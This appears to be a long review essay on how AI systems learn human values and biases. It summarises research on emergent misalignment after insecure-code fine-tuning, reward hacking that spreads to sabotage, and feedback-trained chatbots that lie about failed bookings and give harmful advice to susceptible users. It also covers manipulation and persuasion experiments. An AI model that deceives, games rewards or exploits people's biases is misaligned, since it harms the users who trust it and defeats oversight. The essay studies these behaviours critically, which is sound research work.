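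The reader who suggested the power outlets distinguished between what an ideal philosopher would value after long reflection and what people ordinarily mean by "human values". A system trained on text will learn the ordinary meaning, which is contradictory. The reader expected an AI that maximised it to produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world. An AI that serves a particular employee needs a third concept, what she herself wants apart from her lapses. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, this concept has no simple representation because preferences and biases are too entangled.

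### Small training sets in practice

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was for a time the best evidence that a few examples could select the right concept. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. Human judges considered its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Adding 30 longer conversations to the training examples raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to use.

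This fits the idea that examples select among things a model already knows. But a judge who compares answers can't tell whether the model has learned to help people or to write in the tone of the 1,000 examples, because both lead to good answers on ordinary requests.

A model can depart far from what its examples seem to teach. In an experiment first reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model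 answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The 20% applies to questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't measure how often the model would behave this way in everyday use. The model also learned the narrow lesson much more strongly than the broad one, but it still learned the broad one from training examples that never mentioned enslaving anyone.

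*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. It also describes two controls from the original experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code to help someone learn did not become hostile either, though they did learn to write insecure code. The examples in the main experiment fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm people who trust you", and the controls suggest that the models learned some of the second concept as well.

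According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others, though how it spreads is still unclear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that had changed during such training. One of them was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. The model gave more harmful answers when they artificially strengthened this pattern and fewer when they weakened it. The model had apparently learned in pretraining what such characters are like, and training on insecure code made it more inclined to answer as one of them.

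Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect, so the problem can be fixed if someone notices it in time. This also means that a few hundred examples can greatly change which character a model adopts, for better or worse.

The broad concept may even be easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an unsigned summary of later research, reports that separate training runs produced the same internal representation of general misbehaviour. Models that misbehaved broadly also fitted the training examples better than models that misbehaved only in the narrow task. AI safety experts surveyed beforehand did not foresee that narrow training would have broad effects. If the summary is accurate, we can't rely on a model to learn the narrowest concept from its examples, or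 on experts to predict which concept it will learn.

Developers can influence what a model concludes from examples by changing their context. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. The models also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. As in the control with educational code, the context changed the meaning of the same behaviour. Labels may therefore teach a model more reliably when they come with a reason.

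The same could happen with labels for biases. Suppose programmers label twenty of the employee's impulsive purchases as mistakes to teach an AI to recognise lapses. The AI might instead learn that spending money is a mistake, or that her choices in general deserve no respect. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on labelled biases generalises this way.

### Asking which concept people mean

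Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an AI keep several interpretations of its examples and ask people to choose between them when the difference starts to matter. He calls the wider problem concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its familiar features no longer occur together.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test for this created by Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on the problem. An AI learns from labelled photographs in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". It then receives a photograph of an unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY". An ordinary classifier would probably rely on the text, because it is more prominent. Whether that is correct depends on whether the programmers wanted the AI to recognise emotions or read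 text.

The test therefore requires two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The AI may use unlabelled photographs to find them, and in some of these the face and the word conflict. It can then ask a person about just one of those conflicting photographs, and the answer determines which classifier to use for all the others.

The test photographs contain all four combinations equally often, so if both classifiers use only the text, one is right every time and the other half the time, for an average of 75%. Only scores above 75% count as progress. An earlier method worked best when about half of the unlabelled photographs contained a conflict. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% when only a tenth of them did. *Alignment can improve generalisation…* reports a later method that could separate smiles and frowns from red and blue bars, although colours are much simpler to recognise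 than expressions.

Real examples rarely have just two interpretations. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, Armstrong describes pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but an AI could also classify the pictures by any single curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures help here too. If the AI later sees a zero above a one, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ. It doesn't need to treat the left and right halves of a digit as separate interpretations as long as they always match.

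Suppose that all the purchases labelled as lapses were expensive and that the employee regretted all of them. When the AI sees her regret a cheap purchase, it learns that price and regret don't always go together, and it can ask which of the two made the others lapses. Her answer lets the AI reclassify every purchase, while a label for the cheap one alone might have changed only how it classified similar purchases.

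Asking people doesn't by itself exclude the concept "what people will answer", because this concept fits every answer. Armstrong accepts that an interpretation of this kind will always fit the training data best. For example, if an AI learns from videos of happy people, the best fit is the goal of making such videos. But he believes that the next-best candidate will be close to what we want, because happiness in real people explains the videos far better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He told Filan that he believed this strongly but hadn't proved it. Programmers might then exclude the goal of making videos and use the next-best one.

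When nobody can answer, the AI could look for an action that is acceptable under every remaining interpretation. For example, plan A might be worth 10 under one interpretation and 0.1 under another, while plan B is worth 4 under both. Plan A has the higher average (5.05 against 4). But if the AI adds the base-10 logarithms of the values instead, A scores 1 − 1 = 0 and B scores about 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it chooses B. Armstrong mentions this kind of rule as a starting point rather than a complete method.

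Filan pointed out that this approach fails when interpretations are opposites. Someone's past behaviour fits both a wish for a high bank balance and a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin ledger reaches a certain length and a low one after that. No plan satisfies both wishes once the ledger reaches that length. Armstrong would ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse on some future date. This is sensible, but somebody has to supply the extra assumption. That assumption also doesn't distinguish a reward function R from −R if the two have been opposites from the beginning.

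The AI also cannot assume that people already know what they mean. Armstrong's example is the statement in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, which later generations extended to votes for women. He considers this a successful extrapolation, but asking the signatories what they meant would probably not have led to that extension.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

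Language models can now answer many questions about what is good or bad, and people disagree about how much this achieves. The dispute began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which responded to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They had argued for years that aligning advanced AI would be very hard.

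Part of their case, as Barnett read it, was that people can't write down everything they care about. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, you wish for your mother to be far away from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look easier. The model usually follows the intention behind an instruction, and anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reasonable as an average person's.

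He argued that an AI could understand human values and still lie or stay silent about them, whereas GPT-4 provides judgements that people and other programs can use. He thought this came close to the explicit function for rating outcomes that MIRI had considered hard to specify. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

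Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what an AI prefers, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because all of that detail has to end up in the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He also doubted that anyone should put a model of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having a low impact on the world, which he thought the training text didn't teach because people don't have such goals. Another participant answered that people do discuss them, so a model can learn them from text.

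One argument in the exchange was that if a program can ask GPT-4 what is good, very little code is needed to refer to something close to human values. A critic objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes it. Including the model improves the advice but doesn't ensure that the system follows it.

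Other commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, since the fact that its training began with prediction doesn't determine how it makes decisions. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4's ethical behaviour could be fake, but considers it more plausible that the training generalised well. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models care about our preferences, but thought the real question was whether they would still do so when they became more capable or worked towards a goal for a long time. He would become more optimistic if developers could build models that people can't trick into misbehaving, without relying on input and output filters.

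Emergent misalignment is evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Training on insecure code probably did not make GPT-4o forget that people object to slavery. The experiment with the internal pattern suggests that the model kept its knowledge but adopted a different character. The few hundred examples that reversed the effect would hardly have been enough to teach it ethics again. A model can therefore keep roughly the same knowledge of human values while its behaviour towards people changes a great deal.

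Barnett's standard of an average person's judgement may be too low for recognising biases, even as a source of knowledge, because both people and language models tend to overestimate how rationally others choose. A model that recognised that someone had misjudged the odds of a lottery could also exploit the mistake by selling her a ticket.

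## What an AI can do with knowledge of human biases

An AI that knows about a bias can use it for or against the person who has it. For example, the employee gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. A banking app with this information can ask her a month ahead to commit to saving, while she still thinks it worthwhile. A lender with the same information can wait until payday and offer her 4 units now in exchange for 6 a month later. A month earlier she would have refused (2 − 3 = −1), but on payday she accepts (4 − 3 = 1).

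Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's biases than their preferences, however powerful the AI is. For example, a seller who knows only that a buyer likes dark chocolate has to offer her some to get her money, but one who knows only that high numbers raise her bids can profit by mentioning a high number, and she gets nothing in return.

### A model of a video recommender

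Gorman and Armstrong illustrate their argument with a simulated recommender system. Every day it picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos for a viewer and earns 1 point if she watches to the end and 0 otherwise. Each video has ten features with values between 0 and 1. Five relate to preferences, such as genre and characters, and five to what Gorman and Armstrong call irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The viewer has ten matching numbers, which represent her tastes and her susceptibility to each trick.

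Δ_R² is the sum of the squared differences between the video's five preference features and the viewer's, and Δ_p² is the same sum for the five bias features. The probability that she watches the whole video is

P(watch) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

but what she gains from watching depends only on her preferences:

reward = 10 − 100Δ_R²

Anything else she might do with the time counts as 0, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

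Suppose the recommender has to choose between two videos. Video A differs from the viewer by 0.1 on every preference feature and by 0.4 on every bias feature. Video B differs by 0.2 on every preference feature and by 0.1 on every bias feature.

| | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance that she finishes it | Her reward if she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 | 5 × 0.4² = 0.80 | e^(−0.85) ≈ 43% | 10 − 5 = 5 |
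| Video B | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 | e^(−0.25) ≈ 78% | 10 − 20 = −10 |

The recommender chooses B, although she would enjoy A more and would be better off switching B off.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated viewers. A recommender that knew all ten of a viewer's numbers got her to finish about 77% of its videos and gave her an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned recommender, which always picked the video that best suited her preferences, got her to finish about 46% but gave her an average reward of about +3.

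We can roughly check the first result by hand. A 77% chance of watching corresponds to a total squared distance of 0.26. The formula treats both kinds of feature alike, so about half of this, 0.13, should come from preferences. The viewer then gets 10 − 13 = −3 from each video she finishes. If the videos she abandons count as 0, her average is 0.77 × −3 ≈ −2.3.

### Why the recommenders converge

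Other recommenders had to learn about the viewer from what she watched. Each one simulated a thousand possible viewers, gave more weight to those whose behaviour fitted the record so far, and picked the video that this weighted group was most likely to finish. One started with no information about her and succeeded less than 40% of the time at first. Another started with only her preferences, and a third with only her biases. These last two were equally good at getting her to watch, but they affected her differently.

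The recommender that started with her preferences at first offered videos that suited her fairly well. As it learned her biases, it chose videos that exploited them more but suited her less, and her reward fell. The recommender that started with her biases exploited them as far as it could, then offered somewhat better videos as it learned her preferences, so her reward rose. In both cases her reward approached −2.4, because after enough viewing both recommenders had the same information and goal as the fully informed one.

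Even the recommender that started with the viewer's preferences left her worse off than if she had done something else. It never behaved like the aligned recommender, probably because it could predict from the start that videos with middling bias features would work on an average viewer. The aligned recommender and the fully informed one both had perfect information about her preferences, so their gap of more than 5 points comes entirely from their different goals.

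### Knowledge that becomes usable all at once

These recommenders used only part of their data. For instance, they recorded when a viewer stopped watching, but used only whether she had reached the end. A person with the same record might infer that she left at the part she liked least. Gorman and Armstrong say that a system has grounded knowledge when it can connect its data with the things in the world that the data describe. They contrast this with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. It might have counted a search about a nose still dripping after a fight as evidence of flu.

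One experiment modelled grounding with a recommender that started with no information about the viewer. Each time she rejected a video, the recommender was given one of her ten numbers, chosen at random. It soon did about as well as the recommender that had all ten.

A system could also collect data for a long time before it can interpret them. Gorman and Armstrong call this a grounded knowledge overhang. Suppose a recommender has stored the records of 20 rejected videos, and each record, once interpreted, would reveal one of the ten numbers at random. Together the records contain 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8 of the numbers on average. As soon as the recommender learns to interpret them, it can infer most of the numbers, although it could infer none before. People could not have predicted this jump from its earlier performance.

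Human writing contains far more such data. Armstrong hoped that a few labels would enable an AI to interpret it, but they could also release an overhang, in which the AI can suddenly use a large amount of data that it already had. Once an AI can read "I keep putting off saving" as an honest admission, it learns that the writer wants to save and also that she tends to procrastinate. Programmers would therefore need to make sure the AI has the right goal before they supply the labels, because they might not have time to correct it afterwards.

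It is uncertain how sudden the gain would be. Gorman and Armstrong described the jump but didn't simulate it, and their grounded recommender received only correct numbers. An AI that learned from novels and diaries would misinterpret some of them, and it might learn to interpret one kind of text long before another.

### Whether biases are more dangerous to know than preferences

The recommender model can't establish that knowing biases is worse, because it assumes that only preferences carry value. If we swapped the names of the two sets of features, viewers would watch the same videos, but the knowledge we had called dangerous would now be called safe. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that the model treats exploiting biases as neutral, when it can actually do harm. One of their examples is a recommender that counts every click as a success, including clicks by people who can't find what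 they are looking for. Such harm would make biases more dangerous than they are in the model. But people could also enjoy some of what the model counts as tricks, as many do with cliffhangers.

Knowledge of people's preferences can also be used against them. A seller who knows that the chocolate is worth €40 to a buyer can charge her €39, even if she is perfectly rational. A blackmailer needs to know what his victim loves, but the victim doesn't have to be biased. The claim that an AI has to offer people a fair trade if it knows only what they want is therefore true only if the AI can't threaten them and competitors limit its prices.

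A manipulator also has little use for the distinction between preference and bias. To sell someone a lottery ticket, he only needs to predict which offer she will accept, and her policy π is enough for that. Whether she buys for the excitement or because she misjudges the odds makes no difference to him, but it matters a great deal to an AI that wants to help her. The policy doesn't settle which it is, since H(R, p) > H(π). The labels "preference" and "bias" are therefore more useful to a helper than to an exploiter. Unlike the recommender that knew everything, the aligned one needed to know which five features were which.

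An AI that learns someone's preferences from her behaviour also has to estimate her biases, because what she watches depends on both her tastes and her weaknesses. If it ignored the weaknesses, it would mistake them for tastes. Even an AI that learned her preferences from labels alone could compare them with her behaviour and work out much about her biases. Gorman and Armstrong accept that learning preferences also reveals a good deal about people's behaviour, and so gives an AI power over them.

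Their advice is easier to defend as advice about what an AI should learn first. Programmers will probably add normative assumptions a few at a time and correct the AI as they go. Until they finish, its goals will be partly wrong, and if it becomes powerful in the meantime, it may try to prevent further corrections. So it is better for the AI to learn what people want before it learns how to influence them. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) likewise recommends that an AI learn preferences labelled as preferences rather than biases labelled as biases. This counts against Shah and colleagues' known-goals algorithm, which learns a person's errors first.

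### Models trained on users' approval

An AI can learn to exploit weaknesses that nobody has labelled. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs up from users, which is a goal much like the recommender's. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the training program made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. There were four kinds of conversation:

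| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that he is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Encourage him |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

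The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Even a group this small can matter, because the model can treat its members differently without losing anyone else's approval. Suppose susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of honest advice. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is always honest gets approval 98% of the time. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with everyone else gets approval 100% of the time, so training still favours treating the two groups differently.

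Attempts to prevent this often failed. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

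Language models simulated all of the users, so we can't infer from these experiments how many real people would reward such advice. The background descriptions of susceptible users also included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though Williams and colleagues report that the model still learned to target them without these hints. The experiments show that withholding labels for biases isn't enough to protect people, because a model can find a weakness by trial and error during training if the reward depends on it.

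### Hidden goals and psychological tactics

Experiments with real people can test whether knowledge of psychology makes an AI more manipulative. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people each discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help them, one had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a set of tactics from the psychological literature.

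In decisions about emotional problems, such as a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had a hidden goal, and 41.5% with the one that also used the tactics. For purchases, both manipulative agents reached about 60%. Sabour and colleagues report the helpful agent's figure for purchases as 28.3% in their results and 35.8% in their abstract, both far below 60%. The hidden goal did a lot of harm, and adding the tactics didn't increase it. The tactics may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent used them, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden goal.

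*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one side of a question about policy, investments or food supplements. Others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

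In the conversations about policy, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it did not significantly change what people believed or did. It did lead more people to strengthen their existing view about an investment, and more to change their minds about a supplement. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the model disparaged others. These results for individual tactics are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

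A language model's training text already describes these tactics, so giving the model a list of them may add little to what it would do anyway. Without any instruction to use manipulative tactics, 8.8% of replies still contained them, which fits this explanation. These experiments measure the effect of telling a model to use what it has learned about the tactics, not the effect of having learned about them.

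*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight persuasion strategies in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. On a 100-point scale, people moved 8.3 points towards a model's view when researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two strategies based on psychology, appealing to listeners' own moral values and drawing out their experiences with sympathetic questions, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people persuaded by "facts and evidence" weren't necessarily better informed.

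### What personal information adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models persuade people better by adapting to each person than by relying on general psychology. They gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on nine other facts about participants, such as age and party. Personal information increased the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point, compared with about 2.3 points for the instruction to concentrate on facts.

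*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger effect. Its 900 participants held short online debates against another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 21.9% higher than against that same baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

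The original article compared GPT-4 with and without personal information and reported a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, attributes that figure to a calculation error and gives the correct value as 0.07. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with no benefit or a large one, and it no longer supports the claim that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

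Other results are mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader did not make them more so. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) caution that this test used only one model and one way of prompting it. They expect later experiments to find an advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two experiments with appeals for donations. Messages tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first, while messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) can't settle whether tailoring helps, because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

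Hackenburg and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues gave the AI people's opinions and demographic details, but not their biases. A lender who knows that a woman is 45 and votes Labour knows very little about whether she will take a bad loan on payday. A model of how she chooses would be far more useful to him. In simple laboratory tasks, researchers have trained an artificial opponent on a model of human choice and used it to steer people towards particular decisions. Centaur is meant to become a general predictor of choices, and a seller with such a model could test thousands of offers on it before making one to a customer. The small effects of personal information in political debates are weak evidence about how well that would work.

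### Why AI out-persuaded experts

AI can be very persuasive without knowing anyone's particular weaknesses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the conversations about British policy, the researchers measured how far people's opinions moved compared with a chat about something unrelated:

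| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best 10% from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

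The AI seems to have led mainly because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. This counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by finding each person's weak spot.

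The AI may still have been exploiting a bias. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. People may have heard more good arguments, or they may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The second would be a bias, and the AI would have benefited from it without being told to look for one.

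The same team also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or having an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. As with the opinions, the team instructed the AI to give facts, here about what a donation achieves.

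Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. A single conversation may matter little in the long run, unless it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a loan. But an assistant may interact with the same person every day, as the recommender does with its viewer, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.
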